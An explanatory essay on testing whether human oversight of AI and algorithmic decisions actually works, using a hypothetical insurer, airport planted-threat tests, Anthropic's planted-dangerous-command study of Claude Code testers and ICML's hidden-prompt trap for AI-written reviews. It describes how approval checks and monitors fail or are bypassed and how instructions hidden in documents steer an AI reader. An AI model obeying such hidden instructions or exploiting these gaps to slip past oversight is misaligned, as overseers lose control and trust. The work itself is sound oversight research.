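People who start out with AI may never develop the skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. On those three, the people who had used AI performed worse and were less persistent. They had also missed some practice, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean they lost an ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites another experiment that found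 no later loss of skill. If the fraction result also holds for office work, a newcomer who learns manufacturing rules from AI drafts could end up as poorly equipped to check those drafts as Purolea's owner was.

### Do human-oversight rules make matters worse?

A law that requires human review could do harm if reviewers often fail, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Most of the research Green reviews finds that people follow wrong advice from algorithms and often make decisions worse when they override them. Explanations don't reliably help, and automation bias persists even after training. Green argues that requiring human oversight gives agencies false confidence to adopt flawed algorithms and lets managers and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff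 when something goes wrong.

The Michigan case supports the point about false confidence. In fall 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The high reversal rate in cases with an investigator suggests that this promise alone gave little reason for confidence. Green also objects to offering human review only after a decision, because many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for it. Most of the people Michigan accused never appealed.

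The cases offer less support for the point about blame. Regulators fined Robinhood, Bank of America and Citigroup rather than the employees who should have checked. In the Butler Snow case, by contrast, the judge sanctioned three lawyers but not the firm. Green was writing about government, though, and Michigan's agency is the only public body among the twelve cases.

The proposal in Kasneci and Kasneci's *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026) can serve as a reply to Green's article, though they don't discuss it. They agree that much human oversight is "fictional" and recommend testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority to change an outcome. A law could then require proof that the review works, rather than just a reviewer's name.

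There is some evidence that such proof is possible. Green cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading with 105,934 women. The AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial tested people and software together, but it did not measure how well the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

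A rule that names a person also gives a regulator something to enforce. FINRA could act against Robinhood partly because Rule 2360 required a principal's approval.

Green would also keep human oversight, but would require an agency to show that its planned oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm. The main disagreement is therefore about what to do when that evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, while Kasneci and Kasneci would set minimum review budgets, name someone responsible for safety and define failures that trigger a shutdown. Green's approach would have suited Michigan in 2013, before MiDAS had accused anyone. For systems already in use, the shutdown rule is more practical if someone outside the team running the system can enforce it.

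## What evidence would show the same loss of oversight in an organization that uses AI

Both approaches need a way to measure whether reviewers still check the AI's work. Organizations already keep many of the records this takes, although the law does not consistently require them to. Short tests can supply much of the rest. Suppose an insurer uses AI to assess 10,000 claims a day, and its written procedure requires a trained reviewer to approve each assessment. Ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on this work. An inspector who wants to know whether the AI now makes the decisions could use the following measures.

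| Measure | What to collect | Calculation | Earlier case it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Procedures, settings, the account behind each decision | Decisions by the assigned people ÷ decisions assigned to them | Michigan, Robinhood |
| Review capacity | Reviewers' hours, number of items, logged review times | Reviewer time ÷ items | Pressler |
| Override rate | The AI's original outputs, final decisions, an independent recheck | Share changed ÷ share wrong | Michigan's cases with an investigator |
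| Seeded errors | Planted errors and reviewers' responses | Caught ÷ planted | Robinhood, Webull |
| Coverage | Item counts from the source and from the review system | Items received for review ÷ items produced | TD Bank |
| Tracing | Reports and the raw data behind them | Entries that match ÷ entries checked | Aspen, TD Bank |
| Repeated comments | Reviewers' written reasons | Comments that match another ÷ all comments | Pressler, weakly |
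| Explanation | A recent rejection and its file | None; compare the answer with the file | Purolea |

### Who made each decision

The inspector would first list every decision that the insurer's procedures assign to a person, then look up which account recorded each one. Suppose reviewers' accounts recorded 9,400 of a day's approvals and a program's service account recorded the other 600. Software would have made at least 6% of the decisions assigned to people, which is an undeclared hand-off unless a written rule allows it. In Michigan, the "batch" entries in the case log would have failed the first such comparison.

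It is less certain who made the 9,400 approvals under reviewers' names. An AI agent can work through the account of whoever started it, and analysts at Ava shared a password. The inspector could look for approvals made during a reviewer's holiday or in bursts too fast for a person. But if an agent worked at an ordinary pace during office hours, its approvals would look like its user's, so the insurer should give every agent its own account.

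A software vendor can also change who approves an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, used to ask users by default to approve its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a switch in August to a mode in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The new default applied first to individual and team subscriptions, while enterprise customers still had to turn it on. If a company's security procedure requires a developer to approve every command, a new default like this could create an undeclared hand-off that no one at the company chose.

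Users can also make the same change. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed approvals or turned off approval prompts for shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. The inspector therefore needs the settings as well as the decision log.

### How much time reviewers have

The insurer's ten reviewers have 216,000 seconds a day between them, which is at most 21.6 seconds for each of the 10,000 claims, with no breaks or other work. If a proper review takes three minutes, they can complete 1,200 a day, or 12%. The inspector can conclude from staffing figures alone that reviewers are not following the procedure for every claim. At Pressler, the same calculation could have raised concerns before anyone knew about the four-second review.

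The next step is to compare this limit with logged review times. If the average is four seconds, reviewers are not using all the time they have, so hiring more of them may not help. If the average is 90 seconds, the log must overstate review time, because 10,000 such reviews would take 250 hours and the team has only 60. Reviewers may have several files open at once, or leave one open over lunch.

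Even 21.6 seconds may be generous, because the calculation counts the sixth hour of reviewing the same as the first. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation-security research center, describes a study in which airport X-ray screeners performed worse after ten minutes when the workload was high.

People who try to check everything quickly may also find the work pointless. In four workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. Each group had only three people, but the workshops suggest that an insurer short of reviewers might do better to choose which claims people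 read. It would have to write that choice into its procedure.

Review times become less informative once managers set a target for them. If the insurer required at least 60 seconds per claim, some reviewers would open a file, answer email and approve the claim when the minute was up. The log would show a cluster of reviews lasting 60 to 65 seconds, perhaps with no supporting documents opened. If the insurer also required reviewers to open the documents, these reviewers would click on them without reading them.

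A better check is whether slower reviews find more errors. If reviewers catch 30% of planted errors in 20 seconds and still catch 30% in 60, the extra time has not helped them find more. Targets for speed are also a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The insurer should use review times to find impossible workloads, and judge reviewers by the errors they catch.

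### Why an override rate needs a recheck

Suppose the insurer's reviewers change 0.5% of the AI's assessments. That could be a good result if the AI is almost always right. To find out, the insurer can draw a random sample of the AI's original assessments and have experts redo them without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. If the experts find that 5% were wrong, then

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate = 0.5% ÷ 5% = 10%.

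On a day with 10,000 claims and about 500 errors, reviewers made 50 changes. They caught at most 10% of the errors, and fewer if some of their changes replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. If half the changes did that, they caught 5%.

The recheck doesn't have to be large. If it covers 400 claims and finds 20 errors, the AI's true error rate is probably between 3.3% and 7.6%. Reviewers could then have caught at most 7% to 15% of the errors, which is poor even at the high end. Michigan reversed 44% of the unappealed fraud findings it had referred to an investigator, so a recheck of 100 such cases in early 2014 would probably have revealed the problem.

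Reviewers can raise their override rate by making harmless edits, so the insurer should count only changes that affect the outcome of a claim. The experts doing the recheck can also be wrong. If they learned the rules from the same AI, as Purolea's owner apparently did, they will miss the same omissions.

The insurer also cannot assume that people who are good at correcting colleagues will be equally good at correcting AI. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. They were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

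Some products make the calculation impossible because they discard the AI's original output. Draft One, from the police-technology company Axon, drafts police reports from body-camera audio for officers to correct and sign. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes an Axon executive: "we don't store the original draft, and that's by design". The executive said that keeping drafts would give customers more material to disclose in court. In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF concluded that neither a police chief nor an outside researcher could meaningfully audit the product's use. An inspector could still compare a signed report with the video, but couldn't tell which mistakes the officer had corrected.

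### Planting errors, as airports do

Seeded errors directly measure what reviewers catch, and airports have long used them to test X-ray screeners. With *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set threshold need extra training.

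The insurer could plant known errors among the AI's assessments in the same way, as long as it withdrew any missed errors before they affected a claimant. If reviewers caught 28 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. That would be enough to show that reviewers miss many mistakes, but not to distinguish a fairly good team from a mediocre one.

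It takes more evidence to show that reviewers are very good. Reviewers must catch all of 59 planted errors to establish a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because someone who catches exactly 95% of errors has only a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching them all. If one miss is allowed, the test requires 93 planted errors. Good reviewers can easily fail the 59-error test, since someone who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 59.

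At the insurer, each reviewer handles 1,000 claims a day. If one claim in 100 contained a planted error, a reviewer would see 59 planted errors within six working days and spend under four minutes a day on them. Producing 100 believable errors a day for the whole team would be harder. The insurer could reuse errors, but reviewers might start to recognize them.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million false threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The average detection rate rose, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the images before. It wasn't possible to tell from the data which explanation was right, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year.

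As more screeners scored near the maximum, they became harder to tell apart. Buser and colleagues measured this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. By the last half-year, 189 were needed. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images.

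The airport had also run covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored better on the false images were more likely to find these items, but on average they found 79% of them, a lower rate than for the false images. An organization that plants errors should therefore expect reviewers to do somewhat worse with real errors than with planted ones.

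Part of the difference may come from false images that look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some do, which could undermine the test. At the insurer, a planted error might stand out because someone typed the date in an unusual format. Basing planted errors on mistakes the AI has made would reduce this problem.

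Planting errors also changes how people do the work. False images make threats seem more common, which can keep screeners alert. But when the system indicates that a bag contains no false image, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A reviewer who rejected every claim would catch every planted error, so the insurer should also include claims it knows to be correct and count how many of them reviewers reject. The airport study had no usable figures for such false alarms.

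At Robinhood, a single planted application from a 19-year-old claiming five years of options experience could have exposed the weaknesses of both the bots and the principals' narrow checks. But a test has to resemble the mistakes that matter. Draft One can insert silly sentences into a police report, such as one mentioning a flying squirrel, to see whether the officer removes them. This tests whether the officer read the draft, but not whether he would notice a wrong name. Stanley reports that Axon's chief executive said most police agencies would not use the feature.

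### A planted command for 1,053 programmers

Anthropic ran one of the largest tests of this kind on AI-assisted work before it changed Claude Code's default. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The agent's actions required their approval, and partway through each session the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

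Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session.

These figures also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check, since they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. Using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. So the commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, and multiplying the two miss rates would have overestimated the benefit of using both.

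The test may underestimate how careful programmers are with their own work, because the testers had no project to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that constant approval requests do little good. But neither objection easily explains why the same kind of tester did so much worse later in a session. The developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

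Approval rates alone cannot show how many risky actions users overlook. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The difference suggests that users consider plans more carefully, but most individual actions are safe, and users can reject a plan because they dislike it, even if it isn't dangerous.

### Why less approval need not mean less oversight

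A programmer who lets an agent work for ten minutes and then reads and tests the finished code may check it more thoroughly than one who clicks "yes" fifty times. The first programmer sees how the parts fit together and has fewer interruptions. An inspector who counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that the second programmer checked more thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains some evidence that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (the stretches from when the agent starts working until it stops) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. The rise in interruptions fits a shift from approving each step to monitoring, because users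 who let the agent run can't refuse a step in advance and have to interrupt it instead.

The technology news site The Decoder is more skeptical of the same figures and concludes that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The reasons for interrupting partly support this view. Only 32% of interruptions added missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares were the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rose with experience only from about 1.6% to 2.9% of turns.

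The experienced users were also unusual. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the tool, or had a bad experience with it, may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

A fall in interventions can also mean the agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An inspector would need both figures, since the first alone could look like neglect.

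Watching an agent is a good substitute for approving its actions only if the user can still undo any damage. Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken order only after the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built with its models, and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same percentage applied to the insurer's 10,000 daily outputs, reviewers would have 80 irreversible actions to approve each day and up to 45 minutes for each.

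People seem to be less involved in harder work. In the same data, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures may be too high, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People may also have checked the results later, outside the data that Anthropic could see.

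The inspector should record how often agents act without approval, which of those actions nobody can undo, and how often users step in. The most direct test is to plant a fault in an unattended run and measure how long the user takes to stop the run.

### Whether everything reaches the reviewer

None of these tests covers items that never enter the review system. To check for missing items, the inspector divides the number the review system received by the number the organization produced. If the insurer's payment ledger lists 10,600 settled claims and the review system received 10,000, coverage is 94%. The 600 missing claims could be harmless duplicates, or they could be every claim from one partner company.

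The total must come from records that the reviewing department doesn't control, because a manager can raise reported coverage by declaring some types of item out of scope. It also helps to calculate coverage separately for each type and by value. For example, TD's overall coverage figures would not have shown that its software skipped every domestic ACH payment.

An item can reach the software and still have no chance of raising an alert, as happened with most of TD's Zelle payments. For each type of item, the inspector should therefore send through a test item that ought to trigger an alert and check that a person receives the alert.

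An inspector can test whether a report's statements are true by tracing them back to raw data. At TD, checking one payroll deposit could have disproved the reports on ACH coverage. If an AI system wrote the report, the inspector also needs the records the system worked from, since a fluent summary can leave things out.

To find omissions, the inspector has to work in the other direction, from the raw data to the report. At Aspen, that would have meant starting with the filter tester's files. If a firm leaves out one failed result in ten, a random sample of 29 failed results has a 95% chance of including at least one omission (1 − 0.9²⁹). The inspector has to draw the sample, because the firm could choose one that avoids the omissions. If someone has deleted the data, as at Fareva, the inspector can establish only that the records are incomplete.

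### Repeated comments and missing explanations

Reviewers often have to write a reason for a decision. If one reviewer enters "checked against policy, no concerns" for 900 different claims, the inspector has grounds to doubt that the reviewer read them. Statisticians check for fabricated clinical trial data in a similar way. Blood measurements vary, so long runs of identical readings from supposedly different patients suggest that someone copied them.

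Review comments vary less than blood measurements do, and simple cases may deserve identical comments. Pressler's "GD" was the firm's code for approval, so its repetition added little to what the timestamps showed. The inspector should compare comments on claims that differ in important ways and check whether each comment mentions anything specific to its claim.

AI also makes this test easy to defeat, since a chatbot can write 900 different comments as easily as one. In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tried another way to detect AI-written reviews. It let its reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed limited use. Organizers then hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told any AI model to include two particular phrases in the review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by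 chance.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every match, and the organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. These made up about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those who had agreed not to must have been higher.

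A reviewer can easily evade the method by removing the hidden text or rewriting the AI's answer, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless users. It also can't show whether a reviewer who used AI had read the paper. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, one researcher objects that such traps put too much blame on reviewers and leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved. An insurer that set the same trap might catch reviewers who paste whole files into a chatbot, but it would also teach its staff to distrust the files.

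A conversation with the reviewer is harder to fake. The inspector picks a recent rejection from the log, opens the file and asks the reviewer what was wrong, which document showed it and what would have changed the decision. A reviewer who did the work should be able to reconstruct the reasoning from the file. If the reviewer has rejected nothing in six months, the inspector can use a planted error instead. At Purolea, asking the owner which step of an AI-written procedure they had questioned, and why, might have revealed the problem before FDA heard the firm's explanation.

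Articulate people may do better in interviews than their work deserves, memories fade, and managers can invent a justification afterwards. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, an organization could defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible option. The reviewer's answer is therefore useful mainly where the inspector can compare it with the file.

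### When people learn about the test

Airports also show how staff can undermine a test. According to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007), a federal investigator found that someone had warned screeners in San Francisco and in Jackson, Mississippi, about undercover tests in 2003 and 2004.

A larger leak followed in April 2006, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general was testing security at 14 airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, sent an email to about 388 of its staff that described the testers' methods and the appearance of one tester. A senior official recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). Nobody at the TSA told the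 inspector general about the email, though his team still had 11 airports to visit.

The TSA denied that it had compromised the tests, arguing that others in airport security had already spread the warning and that its staff had not intended a tip-off. But good intentions would not have made the later results any more reliable. An insurer can reduce the risk of a tip-off by telling very few people which errors it has planted and by regularly changing the kinds of error.

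A good test achieves little if nobody acts on the result. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US government's audit office, found that the TSA had improved its covert testing but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses this exposed had not fully worked. In 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department had not responded to an inspector general's report on serious screening vulnerabilities after five months. The inspector should ask when each past problem was found and when it was corrected. At TD, where staff had proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments in 2012, these dates would have been among the most revealing records.

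### Cost and surveillance

Langer and colleagues note that checklists are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments on real reviewers take time and expertise and may need repeating when the system or staff change. They suggest combining the two, such as by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive. This would save money, but a checklist result can be clear and still wrong. For example, Robinhood could have ticked the boxes for qualified principals, a written procedure and regular reviews.

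An organization of the insurer's size has enough staff to run the simpler tests. Rechecking 400 claims at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, little more than one day's work for the ten reviewers. Doing this four times a year would use less than 2% of their time. Fixing any problems they find could take far more staff time. If every claim really needs a three-minute review, the insurer needs about 83 reviewers instead of ten, or a new procedure that openly lets software approve some of the claims.

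Timing reviewers and planting errors in their work is also a form of surveillance. It could make a monotonous job more stressful, and managers could use the results to punish reviewers for a workload that management set. Buser and colleagues mention that some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

The insurer can answer many of the inspector's questions without ranking individual reviewers. Planting six errors per reviewer gives 60 across the team, enough to estimate its overall catch rate. A team average could conceal a reviewer who approves everything, so the insurer might still need to test individuals. But if one reviewer catches 28 of 40 planted errors and another catches 32, the difference could easily be due to chance, and retraining only the first would be unfair.
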